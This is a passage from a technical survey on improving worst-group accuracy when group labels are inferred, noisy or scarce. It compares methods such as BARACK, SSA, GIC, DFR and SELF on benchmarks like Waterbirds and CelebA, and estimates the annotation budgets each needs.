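$$(1-a)\,L_g + a\,L_{\text{avg}},$$

where $L_g$ is the loss of the true group, $L_{\text{avg}}$ is the average over all data, and $a$ grows with the share of wrong members. Group DRO on the inferred groups therefore minimizes a mixture of the worst-group loss and the average loss. Random errors pull it towards ERM.

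Even with a poor group predictor, BARACK is at least as robust as ordinary training (ERM), up to sampling error. ERM already has the lowest possible average loss, so a classifier with a lower mixture of average and worst-group loss than ERM must have a lower worst-group loss.

The proof assumes the same $a$ for all groups, although rare groups usually have a larger share of wrong members. It also assumes that the wrong members are a random sample from all other groups, although they come only from the same class when the predictor is given the class. The result explains well why random errors do little harm, but the guarantee is less secure when the model does badly on several groups and their inferred versions differ in precision.

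The same paper also shows that when examples' groups are ambiguous, an inferred group can have the right average loss even if it is wrong about individual examples. Suppose 100 photographs of waterbirds are so foggy that nothing in the image indicates the background, and 30 were taken on land. Giving the label "land" to a random 30 would be correct for only about nine of them. But any classifier would have the same average loss on the random 30 as on the true 30, apart from chance, because nothing in the images distinguishes them.

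Sohoni and colleagues prove this in general for group labels drawn at random from the true probability of each group given the image and its class, but BARACK picks the most probable label. In this example, that would put all 100 foggy photographs in the water group. The inferred land group would then lack the foggy images that belong in it, so group DRO would underestimate the true land group's loss.

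The condition about true probabilities is hard to meet. A predictor trained on a few dozen images may be unsure about a background that any person could identify, because it has too little training data. The final classifier may well distinguish the images that the predictor confuses, and random labels then mix examples that the classifier treats differently.

### An exact result for random label noise

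The effect of random errors on last-layer retraining has an exact formula under simple assumptions. *Robustness to Subpopulation Shift with Domain Label Noise* (Stromberg, Ayyagari and colleagues, 2024) studies two equally common classes and an attribute with two values. Each of the two minority groups makes up a share $\pi_0$ of the data, and each majority group makes up $\tfrac12 - \pi_0$. The attribute label is wrong with the same probability $p$ in every group, and the class label is always right.

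Take 10,000 images with $\pi_0 = 2.5\%$, so that each class has 250 minority and 4,750 majority images. With 5% noise:

1. The apparent minority of each class keeps 237.5 of its true members on average and gains 237.5 from the majority. It has 475 images, and half of them are wrong.
2. The apparent majority has the other 4,525 images, including 12.5 from the true minority.
3. Balancing by subsampling cuts the apparent majority to 475 images, of which about 1.3 belong to the true minority.
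4. The balanced class has 950 images, including about 239 from the true minority. That is 25.1% of the class, or 12.6% of the whole balanced set, when it should have been 25%.

In general, each apparent minority group is a share $\tilde\pi = (1-p)\pi_0 + p(\tfrac12-\pi_0)$ of the data, and the true share of each minority group after balancing is

$$\pi' = \frac{(1-p)\,\pi_0}{4\tilde\pi} + \frac{p\,\pi_0}{4(\tfrac12 - \tilde\pi)}.$$

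The first fraction is a quarter of the precision of the apparent minority. The second is a quarter of the share of true minority examples in the apparent majority. That share is usually tiny, so the precision almost entirely determines how much balance remains.

Training no longer uses the attribute labels once the balanced set exists, so retraining on it is equivalent to ordinary training on clean data in which each minority group has share $\pi'$. With unlimited data, reweighting gives the same classifier as subsampling.

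To turn the share into an accuracy, Stromberg and colleagues assume a linear classifier trained with squared loss on groups of the same symmetric shape, such as Gaussians. Let $D$ be the distance between the class means and $S$ the distance between the means of the two attribute values, both in standard deviations and in unrelated directions. The worst-group accuracy is

$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{D^2 - cS^2}{2\sqrt{D^2 + c^2S^2}}\right), \qquad c = \frac{1-4\pi'}{1 + 2\pi'(1-2\pi')S^2},$$

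where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of one group, for instance the normal one. The number $c$ measures how much the classifier relies on the spurious attribute. It is zero when $\pi'$ is 25%.

The last column of the next table gives the formula's results for normal distributions with $D = 3$ and $S = 4$, values that make the attribute easier to detect than the class.

| Label noise | Precision of the apparent minority | Recall | True share of each minority group after balancing | Worst-group accuracy |
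|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100% | 100% | 25.0% | 93.3% |
| 1% | 84% | 99% | 21.0% | 92.1% |
| 5% | 50% | 95% | 12.6% | 87.6% |
| 10% | 32% | 90% | 8.2% | 81.7% |
| 20% | 17% | 80% | 4.7% | 70.1% |
| 50% | 5% | 50% | 2.5% | 54.5% |

Stromberg and colleagues prove that, with balancing, worst-group accuracy falls steadily from its clean value to ERM's as noise in the group labels rises to 50%. At that level the labels contain no information, so balancing doesn't help.

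With 5% noise, the minority groups have only half their intended share, but worst-group accuracy falls by less than 6 points and remains 33 points above ERM's. Most of the benefit comes from the first increases in the minority's weight, which is why an inferred group with many wrong members can still be useful.

The direction of the errors matters a lot. If 10% of the majority labels were wrong and all the minority labels were right, the true share after balancing would be 8.6%, nearly as bad as with errors in both directions. If 10% of the minority labels were wrong and all the majority labels were right, the share would stay at about 25%, though subsampling would leave slightly less data. For methods that balance groups, a predictor should therefore require stronger evidence to add an example to a rare group than to leave one out.

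### Noisy annotations on real data

Stromberg and colleagues tested the theory by randomly flipping attribute labels and then retraining the last layer of a network. They cite evidence that people can mislabel up to 40% of images, so such noise matters even for annotations made by hand. The table gives worst-group accuracy in percent. The first four columns of results use reweighting by group.

| Dataset | No noise | 5% noise | 10% noise | 20% noise | Weights by class only | No weights |
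|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | 86.1 | 82.6 | 82.4 | 78.7 | 73.9 | 44.3 |
| MultiNLI | 74.3 | 69.2 | 66.2 | 65.9 | 65.1 | 65.4 |
| Coloured MNIST | 95.2 | 94.6 | 94.0 | 93.1 | 91.9 | 91.8 |
| Waterbirds | 90.9 | 91.0 | 91.0 | 90.9 | 91.4 | 87.4 |
| CivilComments | 81.1 | 81.0 | 80.9 | 80.7 | 81.5 | 58.6 |

Noise has the largest effect on MultiNLI, where 5% noise removes more than half of the advantage over using no weights, and 10% removes almost all of it. Only about 2% of the entailments in the retraining data contain a negation word, so 5% noise reduces the precision of that group to 30%. Blond men are 6% of blond faces, so the same noise reduces the precision of their group only to 55%.

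CelebA looks more resistant to noise in the group labels than it is. The noise doesn't affect the class labels, so reweighting with noisy groups still gives blond and non-blond faces equal weight, and balancing the classes alone already reaches 73.9%. With 20% noise, the group labels improve on that by only about 40% as much as clean labels do.

Noise in the group labels hardly matters on Waterbirds and CivilComments. Stromberg and colleagues retrained on half of the validation set, which in Waterbirds is balanced between backgrounds. With $\pi_0 = 25\%$, the formula gives 25% for any amount of noise, since shuffling labels can't unbalance balanced data. Retraining on this validation set therefore doesn't test how well a method tolerates wrong group labels.

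Their own method, Regularized Annotation of Domains (RAD), ignores the annotations and infers the minority from a classifier's errors. RAD first fits a linear classifier on the frozen features with a very strong penalty on the absolute size of the weights. The penalty limits the classifier to a few features, which tend to be the spurious ones on imbalanced data, so the examples it misclassifies are probably minority examples. RAD then trains a second linear classifier on all the data, with a larger weight on those examples.

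The type of penalty in the first step strongly affects worst-group accuracy on some datasets. When Stromberg and colleagues penalized squared weights instead, which doesn't force a choice between features, worst-group accuracy fell from 83.5% to 68.4% on CelebA and from 81.6% to 51.2% on CivilComments, but barely changed on Waterbirds.

RAD reached 83.5% on CelebA, 68.5% on MultiNLI and 94.1% on coloured MNIST. According to the abstract, it beats methods that use annotations with only 5% noise, but in the detailed results the crossover is closer to 10% on these three datasets. On CelebA with 5% noise, subsampling with the noisy labels reached 84.1%. The paper's conclusion that robustness to noisy annotations requires ignoring them altogether is therefore too strong. RAD also used data with true group labels to choose its settings, so it would not suit someone whose only annotations are noisy.

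### Why imprecise groups still help

The theory suggests comparing an inferred group's precision with the minority's share of its class, which is the precision of random guessing. Sohoni and colleagues report the following values for GEORGE, each the minimum over the runs in the last column.

| True group | Share of its class | Precision | Recall | Runs that reached both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds on land | 5% | 19% | 91% | 100% |
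| Landbirds on water | 5% | 33% | 93% | 100% |
| Eights in U-MNIST | 1.2% | 54% | 74% | 80% |

Waterbirds on land are nearly four times as common in their cluster as in the class as a whole, and eights are 44 times as common in theirs. The final results follow the same order, with GEORGE closing 47% of the gap to true labels on Waterbirds and 62% on U-MNIST. Two datasets are too few to establish a rule, particularly since ERM does badly on one and well on the other.

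Precision alone doesn't predict worst-group accuracy, even on the same dataset. In the CelebA experiment of Stromberg and colleagues, with 20% noise, the group labeled as blond men had a precision of about 20%, and worst-group accuracy was 78.7%. GEORGE's cluster for blond men was not much less precise, but GEORGE's worst-group accuracy was 25 points lower. The training methods differ, which may explain much of the gap. Another reason may be that random noise adds typical blond women to the group, whereas GEORGE's cluster collected the blond women who were hardest to recognize.

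In BARACK, Sohoni and colleagues tested whether a predictor's errors are worse than random ones. They started from the true group labels and flipped labels at random until the rate of confusion between every two groups matched the predictor's. They then ran group DRO on the resulting labels. Worst-group accuracy was about the same as with the real predictions in most settings, but the real errors did more damage on U-MNIST with few labelled examples.

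The random version reused BARACK's training settings without separate tuning, which may have put it at a slight disadvantage. The test also compares only the kind of error, since the number of errors is equal by design. It supports the assumption behind Corollary 3, that the predictor's errors are close to random within each group, but it doesn't show that those errors are harmless.

On U-CIFAR10, the group predictor recognized only 67.9% of the airplanes, but worst-group accuracy still rose from 88.4% with ERM to 94.5%, about 70% of the gain possible with true labels. Airplanes are only 1.7% of the vehicles in the training set. If the predictor mistook 3% of the other vehicles for airplanes, the inferred group would have about 150 correct members and 360 wrong ones, a precision of only 29%. Group DRO could still give airplanes 17 times their normal weight within the class.

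Zhu and colleagues' results support the same conclusion. Their method, PPA, trains a classifier to predict the inferred groups and corrects for their unequal sizes. Replacing the inferred groups with true ones raised its worst-group accuracy by at most 2.5 points on Waterbirds and CelebA, and by half a point on a version of MetaShift. Group DRO with true group labels and the same CLIP ResNet-50 features reached 75.1% on Waterbirds, 9 points less than PPA with inferred groups. In this comparison, the choice of second stage affected worst-group accuracy more than errors in the inferred groups did.

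### Errors with a pattern

Han and Zou (2024), in *Improving Group Robustness on Spurious Correlation Requires Preciser Group Inference*, argue that inferred groups should be more accurate, but that some of the remaining errors are useful. Their method, GIC, trains a classifier to predict the spurious attribute without attribute labels, using a second dataset with different group proportions.

In the Waterbirds training set, about 85% of the birds on water are waterbirds. In the validation set, the figure is only about 23%. The relation between background and class changes from one dataset to the other, whereas the relation between the bird itself and its class does not. GIC therefore looks for a prediction $\hat a$ that agrees with the class in the training data but whose relation to the class changes as much as possible. It minimizes

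$$H(y, \hat a) - \gamma\, \mathrm{KL}\big(P_{\text{train}}(y \mid \hat a)\,\big\|\,P_{\text{comp}}(y \mid \hat a)\big).$$

The first term is the usual classification loss on the training set. The second measures the change between the training set and the comparison set, and $\gamma$ sets its weight. If the comparison set has no class labels, GIC uses the image features instead.

GIC found more than 60% of the minority examples on each of the paper's four datasets, and more than 80% on coloured MNIST, CelebA and CivilComments. It was more precise than earlier methods on almost all of the datasets. The CelebA result is surprising because the groups have nearly the same proportions in the training and validation sets. Han and Zou note that GIC reduces to an ordinary classifier's predictions when the proportions don't differ. Part of its success on CelebA may therefore come from using a simple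 classifier on general pretrained features.

Better labels helped with all four second stages tested. Compared with groups based on an ordinary classifier's errors, GIC's groups raised worst-group accuracy by 0.3 to 4.6 points on Waterbirds and by 4.9 to 8.8 points on CelebA. The accuracy still lost to label errors depended heavily on the second stage. *Mixup* in the table means training on blends of two images, either from the same class with different attributes or from different classes with the same attribute.

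| Second stage | Waterbirds, GIC groups | Waterbirds, true groups | CelebA, GIC groups | CelebA, true groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group DRO | 80.2% | 89.9% | 82.1% | 87.2% |
| Mixup | 86.3% | 89.2% | 89.4% | 89.3% |

With group DRO, the gap between using inferred and true group labels is 9.7 points on Waterbirds and 5.1 on CelebA. With Mixup, the gap is 2.9 points on Waterbirds and disappears on CelebA.

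Han and Zou explain this by examining GIC's errors. On CelebA, GIC tends to label women with short hair as men and men with long hair as women. On Waterbirds, it tends to label water backgrounds with prominent trees as land. They call this *semantic consistency*, because images that look alike end up in the same group even if their true labels differ.

They acknowledge that such errors hurt methods based on resampling, because blond women take places meant for blond men, but they think the errors help Mixup. Blending a long-haired blond woman with a long-haired blond man still produces a blond face with long hair, so it does little to weaken the link between blond hair and long hair. Blending her with a short-haired woman whom GIC has labelled a man weakens that link more.

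The idea is plausible, and it may apply beyond Mixup. If a network uses hair length as a shortcut, it will also do badly on blond women with short hair, and giving them more weight discourages the same shortcut that harms blond men. Blond men with long hair are probably easy for such a network, so leaving them among the women would do little damage. Misplaced examples are harmless when they are hard for the same reason as the minority, but they do harm when they are hard for another reason, such as poor lighting. Missing minority examples also does harm when the classifier gets those examples wrong.

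The evidence that the errors help is weak, however. GIC with Mixup beats Mixup with true labels only on CelebA, by 0.1 points, and the results with true labels vary by about a point between runs. Mixup did better with true labels on Waterbirds and coloured MNIST, and the two were practically equal on CivilComments. BARACK's random-flip test would be a fairer check, because if GIC's errors are useful, Mixup should do worse with the same number of random errors than with GIC's.

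## How many group annotations are enough

Papers on inferred groups report their annotation budgets in different units. SSA trains its group predictor partly on unlabelled data, and Nam and colleagues report the share of a benchmark's validation set that had group labels. BARACK trains its predictor only on labelled examples, and Sohoni and colleagues report the number of labelled training examples per group. The method uses the same number again for validation. Neither figure measures the work an annotation project would take, which depends mostly on how many examples someone has to look at before finding enough from the rarest group.

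### The price of 32 rare examples

BARACK's setting on CelebA uses 32 training examples per group, and the rarest group is blond men. The class labels already show which faces are blond, so an annotator can search only those faces, of which 5.7% in the training set are men. Finding 32 blond men this way takes about 560 annotations on average, or about 730 for a 95% chance of success. Drawing faces at random from the whole training set, where blond men make up 0.85%, takes about 3,760 annotations on average.

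The other groups require few additional annotations. The search for blond men also turns up hundreds of blond women, and about 66 non-blond faces are enough to find 32 men and 32 women. Most of the blond women's labels are not needed. Sohoni and colleagues discarded such extra labels to make all groups equally large, and found that keeping them made no meaningful difference. Including the validation labels, BARACK's setting requires about 1,200 annotations if the annotator uses the class labels, and about 7,200 otherwise.

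The Waterbirds training set has only 56 images of waterbirds on land, so an experiment with 64 annotated images per group is impossible. Even 32 is 57% of that group, and finding them requires annotating about 57% of all the waterbirds, or about 640 images.

Validation labels should be counted separately because a small validation set gives a noisy estimate of worst-group accuracy. If a model's true accuracy on the rarest group is 85%, the standard error of the estimate is 13 points with 8 examples, 6 points with 32 and just under 3 points with the 182 blond men in CelebA's full validation set. Comparing two models on the same images is less noisy, since both tend to fail on the same hard ones. But searching over many settings will still tend to select models that happened to do well on a few images.

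### Accuracy against the number of labels

Nam and colleagues ran SSA with group-labelled sets of four sizes. The table compares SSA's worst-group accuracy with that of JTT, which uses the labels only for tuning.

| Share of validation set labelled | Waterbirds labels | SSA | JTT | CelebA labels | SSA | JTT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1,199 | 89.0% | 86.7% | 19,867 | 89.8% | 81.1% |
| 20% | 240 | 88.9% | 84.0% | 3,973 | 88.9% | 81.1% |
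| 10% | 120 | 88.9% | 86.9% | 1,987 | 90.0% | 81.1% |
| 5% | 60 | 87.1% | 76.0% | 993 | 86.7% | 82.2% |

With group labels for a tenth of the validation set, SSA matched group DRO trained on true labels for every image, and with a twentieth it scored only about two points lower. JTT's result on Waterbirds moved up and down as the number of labels shrank, then fell by 11 points. This is unsurprising when the settings are chosen using about seven images of waterbirds on land.

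The number of rare examples with labels differs widely, which the percentages don't show. The next table gives counts for the rarest group, calculated from the composition of each validation set, except for the CelebA count, which Nam and colleagues report.

| Dataset | Labels at 5% | From the rarest group | SSA with 5% | SSA with 100% | Group DRO, true labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 60 | about 7 | 87.1% | 89.0% | 89.2% |
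| CelebA | 993 | 8 | 86.7% | 89.8% | 88.5% |
| MultiNLI | 4,123 | about 31 | 76.5% | 76.6% | 76.6% |
| CivilComments | 2,259 | about 106 | 69.5% | 69.9% | 69.1% |

Cutting the labels to 5% of the validation set lowered performance by at most half a point when that 5% included 30 or more rare examples, and by two to three points when it included seven or eight. Four datasets are too few to establish a threshold, but a target of a few dozen examples from the rarest group seems more useful for SSA than any percentage.

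BARACK's results cover a similar range. The numbers in parentheses are for group DRO on the labelled examples alone, without spreading the labels.

| Labelled training examples per group | Waterbirds | CelebA | U-MNIST | U-CIFAR10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 83.0% (76.4%) | 81.1% (56.9%) | 96.2% (66.9%) | 90.4% (83.4%) |
| 16 | 86.9% (83.9%) | 83.0% (75.5%) | 96.4% (77.4%) | 90.5% (86.0%) |
| 32 | 89.6% (86.9%) | 83.8% (76.6%) | 96.9% (85.4%) | 94.5% (88.6%) |
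| 64 | – | 84.3% (79.0%) | 97.4% (89.6%) | 95.2% (91.7%) |
| All (group DRO) | 90.9% | 89.3% | 98.6% | 97.0% |

Spreading the labels helps most when there are few of them. On CelebA, it adds 24 points with 8 labels per group but only 5 points with 64. The returns from more labels also diminish quickly there. Going from 8 to 64 per group gains BARACK 3 points and leaves it 5 points short of group DRO with all true labels.

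Having few group labels can make worst-group accuracy vary more between labelled sets, as well as lowering its average. Sohoni and colleagues drew a new labelled set for each of ten runs. On Waterbirds, the standard deviation of worst-group accuracy was 5.9 points with eight labels per group and 0.9 points with 32. A real project draws only one labelled set, so the extra labels reduce the risk of low accuracy from an unlucky draw.

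At 32 labels per group, BARACK beat every method that doesn't use training group labels on three of the four datasets. On U-MNIST, it reached 96.9%, slightly below the 97.2% of EIIL, which infers groups from the predictions of an ERM model. The difference is well within the variation between runs. BARACK also used far fewer group labels, 640 in total, while EIIL had them for the whole validation set of 12,000 digits.

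SSA appears to use its labels more efficiently than BARACK on CelebA. It reached 86.7% with eight labelled blond men, including those used for tuning, while BARACK reached 84.3% with 128. SSA may misclassify fewer blond women as men, or differences in the two papers' training settings may explain the gap. SSA's gender predictor recognized fewer of the remaining blond men than BARACK's did with 32 labels per group, so finding more of them doesn't explain SSA's higher score.

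### Spending the labels on the last layer

A group-labelled set can also be used to refit a network's last layer without inferring any groups, as Kirichenko and colleagues do in *deep feature reweighting* (DFR). In *Towards Last-layer Retraining for Group Robustness with Fewer Annotations*, LaBonte, Muthukumar and Kumar (2023) tested how much DFR depends on group labels. They refit the last layer on half of each validation set, balancing that half by group, by class or not at all.

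| Worst-group accuracy after refitting | Waterbirds | CelebA | CivilComments | MultiNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unbalanced | 88.0% | 41.9% | 57.6% | 64.6% |
| Balanced by class | 92.6% | 73.7% | 80.4% | 64.7% |
| Balanced by group (DFR) | 92.4% | 87.0% | 81.8% | 70.8% |

Using group labels instead of class labels adds 13 points on CelebA and 6 on MultiNLI, but little or nothing on the other two datasets. The Waterbirds validation images are already balanced between backgrounds.

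In another experiment, LaBonte and colleagues varied the number of minority examples in the refitting set. On CelebA, they started with 92 faces from each group and replaced some of the blond men with blond women. Worst-group accuracy was 88.7% with 92 blond men, 83.7% with 46, 78.2% with 23 and 72.0% with about 12. ERM reached 44.1%, so 23 blond men gave over three quarters of the improvement that 92 did. On CivilComments, the number of minority examples made almost no difference.

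This understates how useful 23 labelled men can be, because the refitting used the group labels only to build the set, not to balance it. Someone who knew that a set contained 23 blond men and 161 blond women could give each man seven times the weight of each woman.

The group-labelled examples should be ones the network has not trained on. *ProME* (August 2026) tests this directly by keeping the features fixed and changing only the source of the group-labelled data used to refit the last layer. On Waterbirds, worst-group accuracy was 92.5% after refitting on validation images and 73.8% after refitting on training images. On CelebA, the figures were 89.4% and 87.6%.

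*ProME* attributes the difference to the size of the smallest group. This fits Waterbirds, where the training set has 56 waterbirds on land and the validation set has 133. It also fits a coloured-digit experiment in which the gap closed as the smallest training group grew. But it can't explain CelebA, where the validation set was slightly more useful even though it has only 182 blond men and the training set has 1,387. This is probably because a network's features make even the exceptions it memorized during training look easy to classify.

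LaBonte and colleagues found the same pattern without any group labels. They held out 5% of the training data, trained a network on the rest, and refitted its last layer on the held-out part, balancing the classes both times. Compared with class-balanced ERM on all the training data, worst-group accuracy rose from 66.3% to 74.1% on CelebA and from 60.2% to 80.7% on CivilComments. It stayed the same on Waterbirds and fell by 3 points on MultiNLI, evidently because the first network needed all the data there. Refitting on examples the network had already seen raised worst-group accuracy on CelebA and CivilComments by less than 2 points. Since the procedure needs no group annotations, it is a sensible baseline to try before collecting any.

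**Inferred groups after refitting.** Once there are enough labels to refit the last layer, the quality of inferred groups may hardly matter. *ProME* trains its features on two inferred groups, which it forms by splitting the training data at the median margin. Its Waterbirds experiments compare this method with three variants. One splits by loss instead of margin, one takes the margins from a separate frozen network, and one ignores the groups. Before refitting, worst-group accuracy ranged from 69.0% to 81.2% across the four versions. After refitting on the labelled validation set, it ranged from 90.3% to 91.6%, and the version that ignored the groups reached 90.7%.

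The labels can also help choose which features to keep. On CelebA, refitting the last layer of one saved version of the network gave 86.9%. Refitting the last layer of several versions, saved at different points in training, and keeping the one with the best validation result gave 89.3%.

The next table gives results for methods that use the validation labels in different ways. Except for SELF, which LaBonte and colleagues introduced, the figures come from the comparison in *ProME*, which repeats published numbers. Training settings differ, so gaps of a point or two mean little.

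| Method | Use of group labels | Waterbirds | CelebA |
|---|---|---|---|
| XRM with group DRO | None | 88.1% | 89.1% |
| Automatic feature reweighting | Tuning | 90.4% | 82.0% |
| SELF | Tuning | 93.0% | 83.9% |
| SSA | Group predictor, tuning | 89.0% | 89.8% |
| DFR | Last layer, tuning | 92.9% | 88.3% |
| Group-robust sample reweighting | Example weights, tuning | 92.9% | 87.0% |
| *ProME* | Last layer, tuning | 93.1% | 89.3% |

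Automatic feature reweighting refits the last layer with extra weight on examples that the first network gets wrong. Group-robust sample reweighting, a method from 2025, also refits the last layer but sets the weights with influence functions. These estimate how a small change in one example's weight would affect the loss on other data. XRM infers groups without any group labels.

With a fully labelled validation set, SSA, DFR, sample reweighting and *ProME* all reach 87% to 90% on CelebA, so it matters little there whether the labels are spread or used to refit the last layer. The two methods that refit the last layer but use the labels only for tuning stay below 84%. On Waterbirds, refitting does better than spreading, but the balanced validation images give refitting an advantage. The case for spreading is strongest when labels are scarce, since SSA reached 90.0% on CelebA with only 1,987.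 XRM reached 89.1% with no group labels for training or tuning, so a given dataset may need none for either, though confirming that would still require some.

### Choosing which examples to annotate

All the budgets so far assume random sampling, at least within a class or group. LaBonte and colleagues designed SELF, short for selective last-layer finetuning, to choose its examples. The labels it requests are class labels, for held-out data that has none, but the same idea could apply to group labels. In its main version, SELF works as follows:

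1. Train a network by ERM and keep a copy from early in training.
2. Run both on the held-out examples and pick the 20, 100 or 500 on which their predicted probabilities differ most.
3. Ask for the class labels of these examples.
4. Adjust the last layer of the fully trained network on them, with balanced classes.

A simple model explains why disagreement should single out minority examples. Suppose both networks add up a core feature $\phi_c$ and a spurious feature $\phi_s$, and differ only in that one of them shifts an amount $\delta$ of weight from the core feature to the spurious one. Their outputs for an example then differ by

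$$\delta\,\lvert \phi_s - \phi_c \rvert.$$

In a majority example the two features have the same sign and partly cancel in this difference, while in a minority example they have opposite signs and add up. If the core feature has size 1 and the spurious feature size 2, the networks differ by $\delta$ on the majority example and $3\delta$ on the minority one. It doesn't matter which network relies more on the spurious feature. This is an advantage over methods like JTT, which assume that the early network does worse on the minority. LaBonte and colleagues found that worst-group accuracy on CivilComments instead fell as training went on.

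The results are less clear than the theory. The table shows how often the chosen examples belonged to the worst group and the final worst-group accuracy.

| How SELF chose the examples | Blond men among them | CelebA accuracy | Toxic comments with an identity among them | CivilComments accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 1% | 80.2% | 7% | 80.5% |
| Largest loss | 25% | 83.0% | 51% | 62.7% |
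| Disagreement with a copy that drops random units | 13% | 85.7% | 13% | 69.9% |
| Disagreement with the early copy | 2% | 83.9% | 24% | 79.1% |

Choosing by loss found by far the most minority examples on both datasets but gave the worst result on CivilComments, 18 points below random choice. The last layer couldn't fit the examples with the largest losses, and its accuracy on them was below 1% after training. Many of these examples were presumably mislabelled or ambiguous. On CelebA, random choice had a standard deviation of 6.4 points, so its lower result may be due to chance. Choosing by disagreement mainly made the results on CelebA more consistent, with a standard deviation of 0.9 points for the early copy.

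However, choosing examples by loss looks useful for finding rare ones to annotate by group. If a quarter of the chosen faces are blond men, finding 32 of them takes about 130 annotations, compared with 560 for a random search among blond faces. Clustering can reduce the number further. Sohoni and colleagues used pretrained BiT embeddings to find a cluster in which 93% of the faces were blond men, so finding 32 there would take about 35 annotations.

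These savings apply to labels used to train a group predictor or refit a last layer, not to validation labels. Blond men chosen for their large loss are the ones the network gets wrong, so accuracy measured on them would be far too low. Accuracy measured on the BiT cluster may be too high, because the cluster leaves out 32% of the blond men, who may be the hardest to recognize. Men make up only 1.9% of the blond faces outside the cluster, so finding ten of them would take over 500 annotations. A targeted search for rare examples therefore still needs a random sample beside it, and that sample may well take most of the annotations.

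SELF needs group labels for tuning, but LaBonte and colleagues report that it still worked well with 1% of them, which is 6 images on Waterbirds and 99 on CelebA. A random sample of 99 CelebA faces includes about one blond man, too few to estimate worst-group accuracy. SELF probably still worked well because most of the settings they tried perform about equally well.

### Why these budgets may not transfer

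Waterbirds is the benchmark most likely to mislead, because its validation set is balanced. SSA's 120 labels included about 13 waterbirds on land, and finding as many in data like the training set would take about 1,100 annotations, or 260 if the annotator looked only at waterbirds. The balance also raises accuracy. In LaBonte and colleagues' experiment with held-out data, class-balanced refitting reached 92.6% with half of the validation set but only 72.4% with 5% of the training set, although part of this difference comes from the smaller size of the training split, about 240 images.

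Results also depend on pretraining. When Sohoni and colleagues replaced BARACK's usual ImageNet network with RotNet, which learns without labels to recognize how far an image has been rotated, 32 labels per group gave 73.3% on Waterbirds instead of 89.6%. Adding random crops, flips and rotations raised this to 83.0%. Group DRO with all true labels also did worse with RotNet, reaching 79.6% without these augmentations and 85.1% with them, so most of the loss comes from the features, and more group labels would not recover it. Medical or industrial images may have no pretrained network that suits them as well as the ImageNet network suits birds.

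**Very small datasets.** In *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, Delzer and Bender (2026) tested correction methods in conditions closer to medical practice. They reduced four image datasets to 800 training and 200 validation images each, and made two versions of each dataset with different group proportions. Each minority group had eight training and two validation images. A ninth test used a real collection of ovarian follicle images, whose smallest group had 93 training images.

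Even with true group labels for every image, the gains were moderate. Averaged over the nine tests, DFR raised the mean accuracy over the four groups from 65% to 69%, and group DRO raised it to 71%. On the two versions of CelebA's hair-colour task, neither method improved worst-group accuracy by more than 3 points, and it stayed between 36% and 43%. But on the follicles, DFR raised worst-group accuracy from 48.1% to 70.8%. Delzer and Bender refitted the last layer on training images to avoid giving DFR extra data, and they acknowledge that this probably weakened it.

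BARACK also had eight labelled blond men for training, and it reached 81.1% on CelebA from a similar ERM baseline. Its network was larger and pretrained, but the more basic difference is that its labels helped it find many of the other 1,379 blond men in its training set, whereas Delzer and Bender's training set contained no others. Spreading labels can make a few annotations more useful only if the unlabelled data contain more of the rare group.

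Having only two validation images per minority group also makes model selection nearly arbitrary, since accuracy on such a group can only be 0%, 50% or 100%. Some results improved when Delzer and Bender replaced the true group labels with labels from clustered heatmaps. For example, mean group accuracy for group DRO on one synthetic dataset rose from 61.3% to 64.2%. They attribute such improvements to the unreliable model selection. On four of the nine dataset versions, the clusters were too poor to use.

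The best method in Delzer and Bender's study uses no group labels. Counterfactual knowledge distillation generates altered versions of each image that change the network's prediction, and has a teacher judge whether the class has really changed. Images in which only the spurious attribute has changed then go into the training set with their original class label. Mean group accuracy rose to 84%. But the teacher has to judge four altered versions of each image, or about 4,000 for a dataset of 1,000 images. Delzer and Bender used a network trained on balanced data as the teacher. For a human expert, judging the altered versions would be more work than labelling the background or gender in every original image.

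**More than one attribute.** The benchmarks also have only one attribute to annotate, and it is known in advance. SSA and BARACK can't correct for a shortcut that nobody has labelled, and annotating the wrong attribute may achieve nothing. With several known attributes, the rarest combination quickly becomes impractical to find by random search. If an attribute breaks its usual correlation in 5% of a class, finding 32 such examples takes 640 annotations on average. If two attributes do so independently, both break it in 0.25% of the class, and finding 32 examples takes 12,800 annotations. With three attributes, it takes 256,000, which is more than the number of images in CelebA.
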